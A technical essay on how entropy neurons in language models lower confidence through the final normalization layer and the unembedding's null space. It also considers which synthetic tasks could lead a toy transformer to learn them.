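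Another of their constructions for FIRST does leave room for one. Multiplying the attention scores by log n keeps s from vanishing, so that it levels off near ±¼ in long strings. The vector that enters LayerNorm also holds a 1 marking the position where the model gives its answer, and the output layer does not read that marker. The normalized logit is

s / √((1 + s²)/6 + ε)

which comes to 0.59 for s = ¼ and negligible ε, or a probability of 0.64. If a neuron cancelled the marker, the logit would rise to √6, about 2.45, and the probability to 0.92. A neuron that cancelled it only on some strings would regulate confidence in just the way that entropy neurons do, though this task would give it no reason to.

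All of these weights were constructed rather than learned, so they don't show what training would find. Chiang and Cholak trained transformers of width 16 on PARITY, with LayerNorm and the same number of layers, but the models failed to learn the task under every setting tried.

A normalization layer can do more than set confidence, which complicates the search for entropy neurons in small models. Conjecture's *Re-Examining LayerNorm*, a 2022 post by Eric Winsor, describes tiny networks whose only nonlinear operation is normalization. One with a width of three learned to separate two interlocking spirals, and a deeper one learned to classify points on a sphere divided into eight alternating regions. They work by stretching and folding the data. Scaling the data up along one direction before normalizing pushes points towards two opposite ends, which approximates taking the sign of a value.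 Adding a constant before normalizing folds the data over, which approximates taking its absolute value. The four-coordinate example contained a simple fold, since 3a and −3a in the fourth coordinate gave the same confidence.

These networks apply further linear layers after normalizing, so the norm helps determine the answer. A final norm can also affect the answer if a constant is added after it. Suppose the second token in the four-coordinate example has a fixed bias of 2 added to its logit. When the neuron is inactive, the first token's logit is 4 and the second's is 2. When the neuron writes 3a to the unread coordinate, the first logit falls to 1.26 and the second token becomes the top prediction. The neuron still acts entirely through the norm, and its weights are those of a perfect entropy neuron, but it now changes which token is predicted. In a toy model with an output bias or a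 LayerNorm shift, an experimenter would have to check that the top token stays the same before concluding that such a neuron regulates confidence.

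## Does a small vocabulary leave room for a null space?

A final norm supplies the shared scale, but an entropy neuron also needs a direction that the unembedding maps close to zero. Counting dimensions shows that a model with fewer tokens than coordinates must have such directions. GPT-2 Small has about 65 tokens per coordinate, so it isn't guaranteed to have them and can only acquire them in training.

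### Counting the unread directions

The unembedding U has V rows and d columns. As before, subtracting the average row from every row changes no probability. The rows of this centred matrix sum to zero, which makes each row minus the sum of the others. At most V − 1 of them are independent, so the matrix has rank at most V − 1. A matrix with d columns and rank r maps a space of d − r dimensions to zero. The number of independent residual directions with no direct effect on the probabilities is therefore at least

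d − (V − 1) = d − V + 1

The norm's gains do not affect this bound, because multiplying columns by fixed numbers cannot raise the rank. Under RMSNorm, a neuron can use all of these directions. LayerNorm subtracts the mean first, so only directions whose coordinates sum to zero can change its scale. Those directions form a space of d − 1 dimensions. The centred unembedding has rank at most V − 1, so its null space within that space has at least (d − 1) − (V − 1) = d − V dimensions.

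| Case | Tokens (V) | Width (d) | Guaranteed under RMSNorm | Guaranteed under LayerNorm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-coordinate example | 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Small toy model | 3 | 64 | 62 | 61 |
| Vocabulary equal to width | 64 | 64 | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-2 Small | 50,257 | 768 | 0 | 0 |

In the four-coordinate example, the two directions are the fourth coordinate and (1, 1, 1, 0). With LayerNorm instead of RMSNorm, the only usable direction would be (1, 1, 1, −3). A neuron could still write to the fourth coordinate, because subtracting the mean turns (0, 0, 0, 1) into (−¼, −¼, −¼, ¾), which lies along that direction.

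When V equals d, the unembedding can be invertible, in which case every direction changes at least one logit. With RMSNorm, one direction is still usable, the one that raises all logits equally. LayerNorm removes this direction if each token has its own coordinate and the gains are equal, because it is then the all-ones direction.

The one-dimensional difference between LayerNorm and RMSNorm can be detected from a model's logits alone. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) collected logits for many prompts, subtracted the average over all prompts to cancel LayerNorm's shift β, and counted the independent directions that remained. GPT-2 and Pythia models, which use LayerNorm, lacked one direction, while LLaMA, which uses RMSNorm, did not. OpenAI's ada and babbage, which they could query only through an API, also lacked one.

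These counts are lower bounds because training can enlarge the null space, for example when two tokens are equally likely in every context and end up with identical unembedding rows. In the three-token model with a width of 64, a random output vector has about 97% of its squared length in the exact null space, so a high null-space fraction there is weak evidence of what a neuron does.

### Two meanings of "full rank"

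An unembedding matrix has full rank when its rank equals the smaller of the vocabulary size V and the residual width d. With 3 tokens and a width of 64, full rank is 3, so the unembedding maps 61 dimensions to zero, and centring the logits adds another. In GPT-2 Small, full rank is 768, so every residual direction changes some logit. The model therefore has no exact null space unless some direction raises all 50,257 logits equally, in which case centring creates one null direction. A small-vocabulary model can have a full-rank unembedding and still have a very large null space, so full rank is not an argument against entropy neurons in such a model.

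Full rank does not rule out a near-null space in a large model either, because rank does not measure how strongly each direction affects the logits. The singular value decomposition of U gives d perpendicular residual directions. Each has a singular value, which is the length of the logit vector that a unit step in that direction produces. Rank counts the singular values above zero, however small.

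Random initial weights give a baseline for how small the singular values of the unembedding matrix U should be. If the entries of U are independent with a standard deviation of 1, random matrix theory puts the singular values roughly between |√V − √d| and √V + √d. The lower limit divided by the upper estimates how much U scales its weakest direction relative to its strongest.

| Tokens | Width | Weakest reading as a share of strongest |
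|---|---|---|
| 64 | 64 | close to 0 |
| 128 | 64 | 0.17 |
| 1,024 | 64 | 0.60 |
| 32,000 (LLaMA2 7B) | 4,096 | 0.47 |
| 50,257 (GPT-2 Small) | 768 | 0.78 |

By chance, a toy model with slightly more tokens than coordinates starts with some directions that its unembedding reads only weakly. An untrained unembedding of GPT-2's shape has essentially none, so any in the trained model came from training.

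### How weak is weak enough?

Suppose the second token's row in the four-coordinate example has a weight of g on the fourth coordinate instead of zero. When the neuron writes 3a, the first token's logit is 1.26 and the second's is 1.90g. The second token's logit is larger once g exceeds 2/3, which is a third of each token's weight on its own coordinate. The norm doesn't affect which logit is larger, because it divides both by the same number.

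A more general estimate compares the two effects for any direction. Let r be the length of the residual vector x, and let the neuron add a vector of length δ in the unit direction v. If c is the cosine between x and v, the new length is r′ = √(r² + 2crδ + δ²). Under RMSNorm, with the gains multiplied into the centred U and ε ignored, the logits change from z to

z′ = (r/r′) z + √d (δ/r′) Uv

The first term rescales the old logits and the second is the neuron's direct push. Rescaling moves the logits by a distance of ‖z‖ |r′ − r| / r′, and ‖z‖ equals √d ‖Ux‖ / r. It is therefore the larger effect when

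‖Uv‖ / (‖Ux‖ / r) < |r′ − r| / δ

The left side is how strongly the unembedding reads the neuron's direction, relative to the residual vector's existing direction. The right side is the share of the neuron's write that lengthens the vector. The table gives that limit for different write sizes and existing offsets c.

| Write length (δ/r) | No offset | Offset of 0.3 | Offset of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
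| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.63 |
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.49 | 0.72 |
| 1.0 | 0.41 | 0.61 | 0.79 |

With no offset, a small write mostly turns the vector and barely lengthens it, so the unembedding must read the direction at less than a twentieth of normal strength. A large offset raises that limit to more than half of normal strength.

Real models do have such offsets. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) cites earlier findings that the weakly read directions carry much of the residual vector's length. Cancedda (2024), in *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks*, reports that on an average token in LLaMA2 13B, the part of the vector in the weakest 5% of directions is less than 0.75 times as long as the rest, and so at most 0.6 times as long as the whole vector. This is an upper bound for 256 directions together, so the offset along any one neuron's direction is probably smaller.

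The top token can change even when rescaling has a larger effect than the direct push. With g = 1 in the example, rescaling lowers the first logit by 2.74 and the direct push raises the second by only 1.90, yet the second token wins. The top token stays the same only if the push is smaller than the gap between the leading tokens. When that gap is small, this condition is stricter than requiring rescaling to have the larger effect.

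### Is GPT-2 Small's null space an artefact?

Stolfo and colleagues found that the singular values of GPT-2 Small's unembedding drop sharply to nearly zero around index 755 of 768. The entropy neurons they selected write almost exclusively to the directions beyond the drop. But before computing the singular values, Stolfo and colleagues applied standard interpretability preprocessing to the weights, and some of that preprocessing deliberately sets directions to zero.

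The documentation of TransformerLens, a software library for studying language models, describes these steps. Its note *further comments* explains that LayerNorm's output always has a mean of zero before the gains and shift are applied. The library therefore multiplies the gains into the unembedding and removes the unembedding's component along the all-ones direction. It also subtracts the average row, as in the dimension count above.

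Each subtraction removes one dimension from the matrix, which can make at most one large singular value small, so the two together account for at most two of the roughly 13 near-zero values. The all-ones direction is certainly one of them, and no entropy neuron can use it. The average-row subtraction produces a second only if some direction already raised every logit equally, and such a direction belongs in the exact null space anyway. TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.weight_processing module* page advises switching off the all-ones step for models with RMSNorm, so LLaMA2 should not have the spurious all-ones direction.

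Multiplying in the gains could create many more small values, because a gain near zero nearly removes a whole coordinate. But the model does this multiplication itself, so any direction lost this way really does have almost no effect on the logits.

Carlini and colleagues reached nearly the same number without processing any weights. Their method for inferring a model's width gave 757 for GPT-2 Small, whose true width is 768. They also examined the model's final hidden vectors over 10,000 queries and found only 757 directions at the default precision. In 64-bit arithmetic they found all 768, but about a dozen of the singular values were far smaller than the rest.

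Their result may also show where the null space comes from. In their notation, the final hidden vector is what the unembedding multiplies, so it already includes the norm's gains. Entropy neurons add varying amounts of length to the unread directions before the norm. If those same directions hardly vary after it, the gains must be suppressing them, and GPT-2 Small's null space would come largely from its final norm. The two sets of directions may differ, though. Comparing the unembedding's singular values before and after multiplying in the gains would show whether the norm is the source.

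The sharp drop seems to be specific to GPT-2 Small. The same method recovered the widths of GPT-2 XL, two Pythia models and two first-generation LLaMA models to within one dimension. In LLaMA2, Cancedda found one very large singular value, whose direction tracks token frequency, followed by a tail that declines only at the end. Yet LLaMA2 7B has entropy neurons that depend on the norm about as much as GPT-2 Small's do. This fits the estimate above, in which a direction can be useful even when its singular value is well above zero.

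### How training could produce weakly read directions

Suppose the residual vector has a component s along some direction v, which varies from context to context, averages zero and carries no information about the next token. Reading it adds noise to the logits. To second order, the noise raises the average loss by

½ · (average of s²) · Varₚ(uₜ · v)

where Varₚ is the variance of the tokens' reading weights, with each token weighted by its predicted probability. Training can lower this cost by making the reading weights equal, and the pressure grows with the square of the component. A neuron that writes large, varying amounts along v therefore causes training to reduce the reading of v, which in turn makes v a better place for the neuron to write. The neuron and its null space could grow together in this way, though nobody has followed the process through training.

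*Small Singular Values Matter* offers some indirect support. It compares weight matrices of trained transformers with random-matrix predictions and finds clear departures among the smallest singular values as well as the largest. Where these departures occur, the singular vectors overlap considerably with the main directions in which activations vary. This finding concerns transformer weight matrices in general, so it cannot confirm the account for unembeddings.

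The formula gives little weight to rare tokens, and most tokens in a large vocabulary are rare in most contexts. Weight decay can then shrink weights that receive few other updates. In AdamW, the most common optimizer for language models, decay multiplies each weight by 1 − ηλ at every step, where η is the learning rate and λ the decay setting. With η = 0.0003 and λ = 0.1, a weight that receives no other updates takes about 150,000 steps to shrink a hundredfold. Many toy models, unlike large ones, do not train for that long.

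In *Lost in Backpropagation*, Godey and Artzi (2026) trained transformers on SpamLang, an artificial language in which every sequence repeats one randomly chosen token, and found that weight decay made little difference to training. This result provides almost no evidence on whether weight decay helps to form a null space. The weight-decay runs lasted 5,000 steps at a peak learning rate of 0.0001, so at the experiment's standard decay setting of 0.01, an unused weight would have shrunk by at most 0.5%. They also compared losses rather than singular values.

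### The dropout comparison

Dropout may also help create a null space. It sets randomly chosen activations to zero during training and scales up the rest to compensate. Stolfo and colleagues suspected that it encourages a model to store information redundantly, leaving some residual directions unnecessary for the output. They compared the unembeddings of two versions of Pythia 160M that differ only in whether they were trained with dropout on the residual stream. The dropout version generally had lower singular values, with the largest difference in the ten or so smallest.

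The noise formula suggests a second explanation. Dropout at a rate of 10% adds noise to each coordinate, with variance about 0.11 times the square of what a layer writes there. Reading a coordinate that receives large writes therefore brings in a lot of noise, even if those writes carry useful information.

The comparison is suggestive, but it covers one pair of models at one size and reports only their singular values, so it does not show that the dropout version has more or stronger entropy neurons. The models' size also complicates the comparison. Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *Why do small language models underperform?*, tracked the unembeddings of the Pythia models during training. In models with fewer than 410 million parameters, the singular values gradually became more equal, then abruptly collapsed into a spiked distribution at about the time performance worsened. If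 dropout delayed or changed that collapse, the two versions would differ for a reason that might not apply to larger models.

Anyone can extend the test to another of EleutherAI's public models, *pythia-160m-attndropout*, whose name indicates dropout in the attention layers only. If residual dropout is what matters, this model should look more like the ordinary model than *pythia-160m-alldropout* does.

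### Why the strength differs between model families

The ordinary Pythia models were trained without dropout, and their entropy neurons are among the weaker ones, which fits the dropout hypothesis. LLaMA2 does not fit so well, since Meta's published training recipe mentions no dropout either. Other obvious differences do no better at sorting the models that Stolfo and colleagues studied:

| Model | Share of effect through the norm | Final norm | Same matrix for input and output | Tokens per coordinate |
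|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | about 80% | LayerNorm | Yes | 65 |
| LLaMA2 7B | about 80% | RMSNorm | No | 8 |
| Phi-2 | about 80% | LayerNorm | No | 20 |
| Pythia 410M and 1B | 30–40% | LayerNorm | No | 49 and 25 |
| Gemma 2B | 30–40% | RMSNorm | Yes | 125 |

Both norms appear in both the strong and weak groups, as do tied embeddings, which use one matrix both to represent input tokens and to score output tokens. The ratio of tokens to coordinates does not separate the groups either, since Pythia falls between LLaMA2 and GPT-2 Small. Because the five families differ in many ways at once, the table can rule out only simple explanations, not a combination of causes.

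Tying the input and output embeddings could make a null space either less or more likely. If the output ignores a direction in a tied model, the input embeddings barely differ along it, so the model loses some capacity to distinguish its input tokens. This also leaves the direction nearly empty for later layers to use. Godey and Artzi found that tying had no strong effect on the final loss in SpamLang, but again they did not examine the null space.

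If a small-vocabulary model ties its input and output embeddings and the gains are equal, every input embedding is a row of U and so has no component in the directions that don't affect the logits. Any offset in those directions must come from position embeddings, attention, feed-forward layers or biases. An anti-entropy neuron works by cancelling such an offset, so it would depend on one of those sources.

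### Other uses for the same directions

Weakly read directions suit any signal that should not disturb the next-token prediction, not just confidence. Cancedda investigated whether LLaMA2 uses the weakest 5% of unembedding directions to carry information over long distances, and found that the model mainly uses them for attention sinks.

An attention head must distribute a fixed total of attention over the tokens so far, even when none of them is relevant. Many heads put the excess on the first token, which marks the beginning of the text and becomes an attention sink. In LLaMA2 13B, an early feed-forward layer writes a very long vector at that position, almost entirely in the weakly read directions. The vector attracts the excess attention and stays until the last few layers erase it and write a normal prediction in its place.

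Cancedda removed the weakest 5% of directions from the residual stream after an early layer, and the loss rose sharply. Removing them only at the first token had a similar effect. Cancedda then swapped these components between unrelated texts at matching positions. The first token's component is the same in every text, so the attention sink remained and the loss no longer jumped.

These directions could still matter at ordinary tokens, including by regulating confidence, despite the swap result. The swap replaces each component with one from another text, so its typical length changes little, and if the swap happens before the last layer, entropy neurons can still write afterwards. Entropy neurons also have a tiny effect on average loss, so an experiment designed around much larger effects could easily miss them.

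Attention sinks and entropy neurons don't have to compete for the weakly read directions, because they mostly use them at different positions and in different layers. But it is hard to interpret why a large model has these directions, since it might have acquired them for attention sinks, with entropy neurons using them only later. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* also found mixed uses. Some features in these directions changed the output's entropy far more than random features did, and intervening on the route through RMSNorm reduced the effect. Other features in the same directions had almost no influence on entropy.

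### What an unread direction costs

A null space reduces the expressive power of a model with a large vocabulary. The model's logits can vary in at most d dimensions, so with far fewer dimensions than tokens it cannot represent every set of next-token distributions. Researchers call this limit the softmax bottleneck, and each direction the unembedding does not read tightens it. A model with V ≤ d has no such limit. It needs only V − 1 directions to produce any set of logit differences, so it can leave the rest unread without losing expressive power.

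Larger models appears to lose little by giving up a few output directions. Godey and colleagues froze several pretrained models and trained new output layers of limited rank on top of them. Performance dropped noticeably only when the rank fell below about 1,000, regardless of model size. GPT-2 Small's width of 768 is already below that threshold, so losing an output dimension should matter more there.

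Godey and Artzi measured the effect by training eight models of about 2 billion parameters with the same transformer layers but between 32 and 4,096 output dimensions. After 11 billion tokens, the weighted average benchmark score was 47.7 with 512 dimensions, 48.5 with 1,024, 48.9 with 2,048 and 49.4 with 4,096. Interpolating between the first two scores suggests that going from 768 dimensions to 756 would lower the score by about 0.02 points. Stolfo's group treated 40 of LLaMA2 7B's 4,096 dimensions as its effective null space, and giving up that many would lower the score by about 0.01. These are rough figures from a different architecture and benchmark mix, but both drops are far too small to notice. A trained model can also give up its least useful directions, which should make the true loss smaller still.

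One of their proofs shows that a model with two output dimensions can give the most likely token its correct probability, to any desired precision, however many tokens there are. The construction places the tokens' rows at different points on a circle and points the hidden vector at the most likely token's row. Lengthening the vector then raises that token's probability from 1/V towards 1.

In the proof, the hidden vector can have any length, but a final norm does not allow this. Adding one dimension, a third coordinate that the output weights do not read, makes dilution possible. With large enough output weights, the model can then again reach every probability from 1/V to nearly 1.

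Vocabulary size also affects how well the output layer passes on the training signal. The gradient of the loss with respect to the logits has V components and must pass back through the unembedding to reach the rest of the model. Godey and Artzi found that this step removes 95 to 99% of the gradient's norm in GPT-2, Pythia, Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen 3. When V ≤ d and the unembedding has full rank, no component of the gradient disappears completely.

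In SpamLang, a transformer with a width of 576 learned to repeat a single token when the vocabulary had 1,024 tokens, but had increasing trouble as the vocabulary grew. At 131,072 tokens, none of the learning rates tested worked properly, although each token appeared in training about 300 times on average. Enlarging a toy vocabulary to remove its exact null space therefore also makes the task harder to learn. If no entropy neuron appears in the larger model, either change could be the reason.

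## Would a synthetic task give a network any reason to build one?

A toy model with a final norm and plenty of unread directions still needs training data that reward it for varying its confidence. Many popular synthetic tasks have exactly one right answer for each input. In modular addition, for example, the model sees two numbers and predicts the remainder when their sum is divided by a fixed number, such as 31, so a model that has learned the rule should always be certain of its answer.

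### Tasks with certain answers

If a model gives the right answer a probability p, its margin m is the logarithm of the odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), and its loss is

loss = ln(1 + exp(−m))

The loss keeps falling as the margin grows and never reaches a minimum. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) proves that once a model gets every training example right, multiplying all its logits by any number above 1 lowers the loss. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025) reports that the gradients come to align with a direction called naïve loss minimization, which enlarges the logits without improving the answers.

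Weight decay eventually stops the growth, at a level set by the optimizer rather than the data. *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen, 2026) trained small transformers on addition modulo 31. The margin kept growing without weight decay, but with it levelled off near ln(1/ε), where ε is a small constant in the Adam optimizer, not the one in the norm. At the usual setting of 10⁻⁸, the limit is 18.4, which gives the wrong answers a combined probability of about one in 100 million.

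Rounding error can also change such a model's confidence. In 32-bit arithmetic, the standard softmax rounds the gradient on the correct logit to zero once the margin passes 16.6, while the gradients on the wrong logits stay nonzero. Barron and colleagues trace a well-known pattern of sudden loss spikes to this error, and their corrected softmax removes it. An experimenter who saw confidence jump in a model trained on modular addition could easily mistake the error for regulation.

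Less confident predictions lower the loss early in training, while the model still gets many examples wrong. An entropy neuron might form during that period, but it would stop being useful as accuracy approached 100%, and weight decay would then tend to shrink its weights. After that, training favours shrinking the part of the residual stream that the unembedding doesn't read, which raises confidence on every input.

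### Noise alone is not enough

Adding noise to the answers rewards a model for being uncertain, but not necessarily for varying its uncertainty. In *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning*, Chen, Bruna and Bietti (2024) trained two-layer transformers on a noisy recall task with 65 ordinary characters and one special noise token. Each sequence had its own target character. The target followed a trigger character half the time, and the noise token followed it the other half.

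In this model, attention found the target, while the second feed-forward layer learned to predict the noise token whenever the trigger appeared. The full model correctly gave the noise token a probability of about 0.5. When the experimenters removed that feed-forward layer, the target's probability rose to about 0.98. The task therefore required no hedging beyond a fixed increase to one logit. An entropy neuron could not have worked in this model because it had no final norm, but adding a norm would not have made such a neuron useful.

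An entropy neuron is useful only if predictions of the same token are more reliable in some contexts than in others. If reliability depends only on the token, so that a predicted 3 is always reliable and a predicted 7 always doubtful, then whatever component writes the prediction of a 7 can include the right amount of uncertainty in the same vector. The context must also contain some evidence of how reliable the prediction is. Otherwise, the model can do no better than use the average reliability everywhere.

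Noise also keeps its effect only if the experimenter draws new samples throughout training or uses more samples than the model can memorise. A model that repeatedly sees the same few thousand noisy examples can memorise the wrong answers along with the right ones, and then become certain of every training answer.

### Noisy copying with ten tokens

Copying with variable noise meets these conditions. Suppose a model sees a digit and a mark indicating whether the digit is reliable. The next token repeats the digit with probability 0.9 if the mark is "reliable" and 0.5 if it is "unreliable". Otherwise it is one of the other nine digits, all equally likely. Both marks occur equally often with every digit.

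The best prediction puts the copied digit's logit above the others by a gap of

gap = ln(9p / (1 − p))

which is ln 81, or 4.39, when p is 0.9, and ln 9, or 2.20, when p is 0.5. The unreliable gap is exactly half the reliable one, whichever digit the model copies.

A model that ignored the marks would do best by assuming a probability of 0.7 throughout, which gives an average loss of 1.27. Using the marks lowers the loss to 1.17. This 0.10 reduction is more than thirty times the change in loss from silencing the top three entropy neurons in GPT-2 Medium, so a toy task can reward variable confidence far more strongly than ordinary text seems to.

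An entropy neuron can make the whole adjustment. Suppose the residual vector contains only a prediction component, of length a, and the final norm is RMSNorm. Adding an unread component of length k·a divides every logit by √(1 + k²). Halving the gap requires 1 + k² = 4, so k = √3 ≈ 1.73. The neuron only has to detect the "unreliable" mark, because the same write works for all ten digits.

Neurons that shift logits directly would need a different correction for each digit, such as lowering the logit of 3 when the model copies a 3 and the logit of 7 when it copies a 7. Ignoring shifts common to all logits, the ten corrections span nine dimensions. Each neuron writes along only one direction, so the model needs at least nine neurons. The simplest design uses ten, each detecting one digit together with the mark.

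The advantage depends on the number of tokens. This table keeps the reliabilities at 0.9 and 0.5 and spreads the errors evenly over the other tokens.

| Tokens | Gap at 0.9 | Gap at 0.5 | Unread length needed (× prediction length) | Fewest direct neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.20 | 0 | no finite length | 1 |
| 3 | 2.89 | 0.69 | 4.05 | 2 |
| 10 | 4.39 | 2.20 | 1.73 | 9 |
| 100 | 6.79 | 4.60 | 1.09 | 99 |

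With two tokens, a reliability of 0.5 makes both equally likely, which requires a gap of zero. Dilution can approach that gap but never reach it. Changing the lower reliability to 0.75 avoids this problem because the gaps become ln 9 and ln 3, again in a ratio of two. But one neuron whose activation can take either sign could then correct both tokens directly, so using an entropy neuron would not reduce the number of neurons needed. If activations can only be positive, it would save at most one neuron.

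In a large model, the number of direct corrections stops growing with the vocabulary because they must all fit into the residual stream's d dimensions. GPT-2 Small would need up to 768 neurons to cover every direction, a quarter of the neurons in its last layer.

Training won't necessarily find the solution that uses the fewest neurons. A transformer of width 64 usually has 256 neurons in each feed-forward layer, so it can easily spare nine. A shared neuron has another advantage, though, because it learns from every unreliable example, while a neuron for one digit learns from only a tenth of them.

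### Rival ways to lower confidence

The final norm constrains every alternative. If the unembedding reads the nine prediction directions equally strongly, halving the gap means halving the length of the part of the normalized vector that it reads. The norm fixes the vector's total length, so the unread part must grow to make up the difference. A model with a final norm must therefore lower the ratio of prediction length to unread length before the norm. It can add unread length, as an entropy neuron does, or shrink the prediction while keeping a constant unread offset. Direct corrections, and all the alternatives that shrink the prediction, rely on such an offset.

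Gated feed-forward layers, which most recent language models use, make shrinking easier. A gated neuron reads the residual stream along two directions and multiplies the results:

activation = Swish(w_gate · x) × (w_in · x)

where Swish is a smooth function that is close to zero for strongly negative inputs and close to the input itself for strongly positive ones. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, define a conditional depletion neuron as one whose output vector points opposite to w_in, while w_gate is perpendicular to both. When the gate opens, the neuron subtracts some of whatever it finds along w_in, whether that is positive or negative. If the gate detected the "unreliable" mark, the neuron could shrink the prediction along one direction.

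In the two-token task, a single neuron of this kind would correct both answers, so it would do as well as an entropy neuron. The ten-digit task would still need nine of them. Gerstner and Schütze examined the weights of 12 language models and found that neurons in the later layers of all 12 tend towards depletion. Llama-2-7B, one of the 12, also has strong entropy neurons, so a model can have both. However, their classification uses only the angles between weights and does not show how much of this depletion regulates confidence.

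Attention is a more serious alternative because it can apply one correction to every token. Suppose a copying head puts all its attention weight on the digit when the mark is "reliable". When the mark is "unreliable", it splits the weight equally between the digit and a position that contributes almost nothing. That halves the copied vector for all ten digits at once, and in a model without a final norm it halves the gap exactly.

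With a final norm, the result depends on what else is in the stream. If there is nothing else, halving the copied vector doesn't change the gap. If the stream also holds a constant unread component as long as the full copied vector, the head has to lower its weight on the digit to 0.38 to halve the gap. The head could also halve the gap by splitting its weight equally between the digit and a position whose contribution is unread and 1.73 times as long as the copied vector. It would then do what an entropy neuron does, but a search restricted to neurons would miss it.

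Small transformers learn to switch copying off through attention. In *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024) trained a one-layer transformer on a task with 64 tokens, in which three trigger characters call for copying the preceding character and all others follow a fixed table of transition probabilities. The trained head copied after a trigger. After any other character, it put most of its weight on the start-of-sequence token, which contributed very little. The same switching occurs in language models. One head in Llama 2 7B is active on computer code but dormant on Wikipedia text. In the toy task, the current character determines whether the head is on or off, so the experiment does not show that training would produce fine gradations between the two. The mechanism does allow them, because softmax weights are continuous.

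The economy argument therefore favours an entropy neuron over direct corrections but not over attention. Judging from the architecture, an entropy neuron should have the advantage in two other situations, though nobody has tested this. In the first, the model works out the reliability only after it has copied the token, when it is too late to adjust the copying head. In the second, several heads contribute to the prediction, and one neuron in the last layer can dilute their combined output without a separate adjustment to each head. In the ten-digit task, the mark is visible from the start and one head is enough, so the model may well use attention instead.

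An attention head can also lower confidence by acting on the logits directly. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied head 7 in layer 10 of GPT-2 Small, the second-to-last layer. If earlier layers predict a token that has already appeared in the text, this head attends to the earlier occurrence and lowers that token's logit. They explain 76.9% of the head's effect this way and report that the head improves calibration. The direction a head writes along depends on the token it attends to, whereas a neuron's is fixed, so one head can correct many tokens, although it has as many weights as about 128 neurons.

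Designers can also build the adjustment into the architecture. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies coordinates of the residual stream that are very large on almost every token. The norm's gains on these coordinates are tiny, around 0.006 in one case, compared with an average of 1. The coordinates therefore contribute little to the normalized output but still enlarge the scale that divides all the others. Entropy neurons use the same arrangement, though here it appears at norms throughout the network and not just at the last one.

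They trained models of 2 billion parameters on 120 billion tokens to test changes to this arrangement. In models that already had gated attention, adding a small learned gate after each RMSNorm reduced the largest activation from about 2,800 to 430 and lowered the loss slightly, from 1.957 to 1.951. Replacing the norms with Dynamic Tanh raised the loss of the ordinary model from 1.964 to 2.216, and training was stable only at a low learning rate. Zhu and colleagues found almost no increase in loss from the same replacement in LLaMA models, so the size of the increase seems to depend on the training recipe.

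Qiu and colleagues did not measure output confidence or look for entropy neurons, but their result suggests that models rely less on long, weakly read components when they have an explicit gate. If so, a synthetic model with gates after its norms would be a poor place to look for an entropy neuron, even if its task rewarded hedging.

### Why equal token frequencies hide the difference

Token-frequency neurons, the other kind of confidence neuron that Stolfo and colleagues found, present a different problem. To identify them, Stolfo and colleagues defined a direction in the space of logits. Its entry for token t is

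v_t = ln(frequency of t) − average of ln(frequency) over all tokens

They ablated each neuron and measured the effect on the loss, then measured it again with the logits' component along this direction restored to its value before the ablation. If the effect shrank, the neuron had been affecting the loss through token frequency.

When all ten digits are equally common, every logarithm equals the average, so the vector is zero and the test has nothing to restore. Moving the output towards the token frequencies is also the same as moving it towards a uniform distribution. An experimenter therefore needs a synthetic task with unequal frequencies to tell which kind of neuron a model has learned.

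Suppose instead that the digits 0 to 9 occur in the proportions 1 to 10. The direction now runs from −1.51 for the rarest digit to +0.79 for the most common. If the errors in the copying task follow the same frequencies, a model with no information about the correct digit should give the most common digit a probability of 0.18 and the rarest 0.018, rather than 0.1 each.

However, unequal frequencies weaken the case for a single shared correction. Suppose an unreliable copy is replaced by a digit drawn from these frequencies, and the model stores the frequencies in a fixed bias on its logits. When reliability falls from 0.9 to 0.5, the copied digit's extra logit should shrink by a factor of 2.1 if that digit is the most common but only 1.5 if it is the rarest. A single entropy neuron that detects only the mark could at best approximate these different corrections.

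The direction in which a neuron pushes common tokens can also be misleading. Stolfo and colleagues studied neuron 417 in the last layer of Pythia 410M. As its activation rises, this neuron moves the output closer to the token frequencies by suppressing common tokens and promoting rare ones. The model apparently predicts common tokens more often than they occur, so suppressing them brings its output closer to the true frequencies.

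The same neuron lowers confidence on ordinary text but seems to raise it on repeated text, where entropy increased when the neuron's activation was kept from rising. This is probably because the copied token is often rare, so suppressing common tokens raises its probability. An entropy neuron's effect would not depend on whether the most likely token was common.

### The "uncertainty vector" and the output bias

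A study by Larry Dial shows how a model can learn to represent uncertainty in a direction that strongly affects the output. It begins with a toy model that predicts digits in the proportions 1 to 10. The model has no layers and a width of one, so it has just one input number and one output number for each digit. The logit for one digit following another is the first digit's input number times the second digit's output number. During training, the input numbers converged to a constant, and the output numbers came to encode the frequencies.

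With a width of two, the frequencies spread across both coordinates. But when Dial started every digit's first input coordinate at 10, the whole frequency pattern went into that coordinate. The gradient on an output weight is proportional to the input it multiplies, so a large input speeds up learning, and inputs with the same sign do not cancel one another. Dial then added the exception that a 3 is always followed by a 9. The large coordinate still learned the general frequencies, and the other contributed more to the exception.

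This toy model has no norm and no neurons, and its confidence never needs to change except in the case of the exception. It explains only how a frequency direction can form. But Dial found a similar pattern in a model of GPT-2 Small's size, with 11 layers and a width of 768, over the first 600 steps of training on web text.

There the process started with a chance initial value. The word "the" makes up about 3.4% of the training text, and its embedding started at −3.7 in coordinate 275, which gave that coordinate a negative average. The output weights of words that often follow "the" moved in the same direction, and the feed-forward layers then pushed most inputs further that way.

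By step 600, coordinate 275 worked as an uncertainty vector, with smaller contributions from coordinates 360 and 573. Putting the whole normalized vector into the best combination of directions gave nearly the overall word frequencies, with a loss of 7.73 against a possible 7.66. Last-layer neurons could push the coordinate one way to express uncertainty and the other way to express certainty. Dial infers this from weights and activations, so the evidence is weaker than an ablation would give.

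Such a neuron is mainly a token-frequency neuron, because its direction strongly affects the logits through the unembedding. But as the uncertainty coordinate grows, the final norm also shrinks the rest of the vector, so a model can use one direction to lower confidence in both ways.

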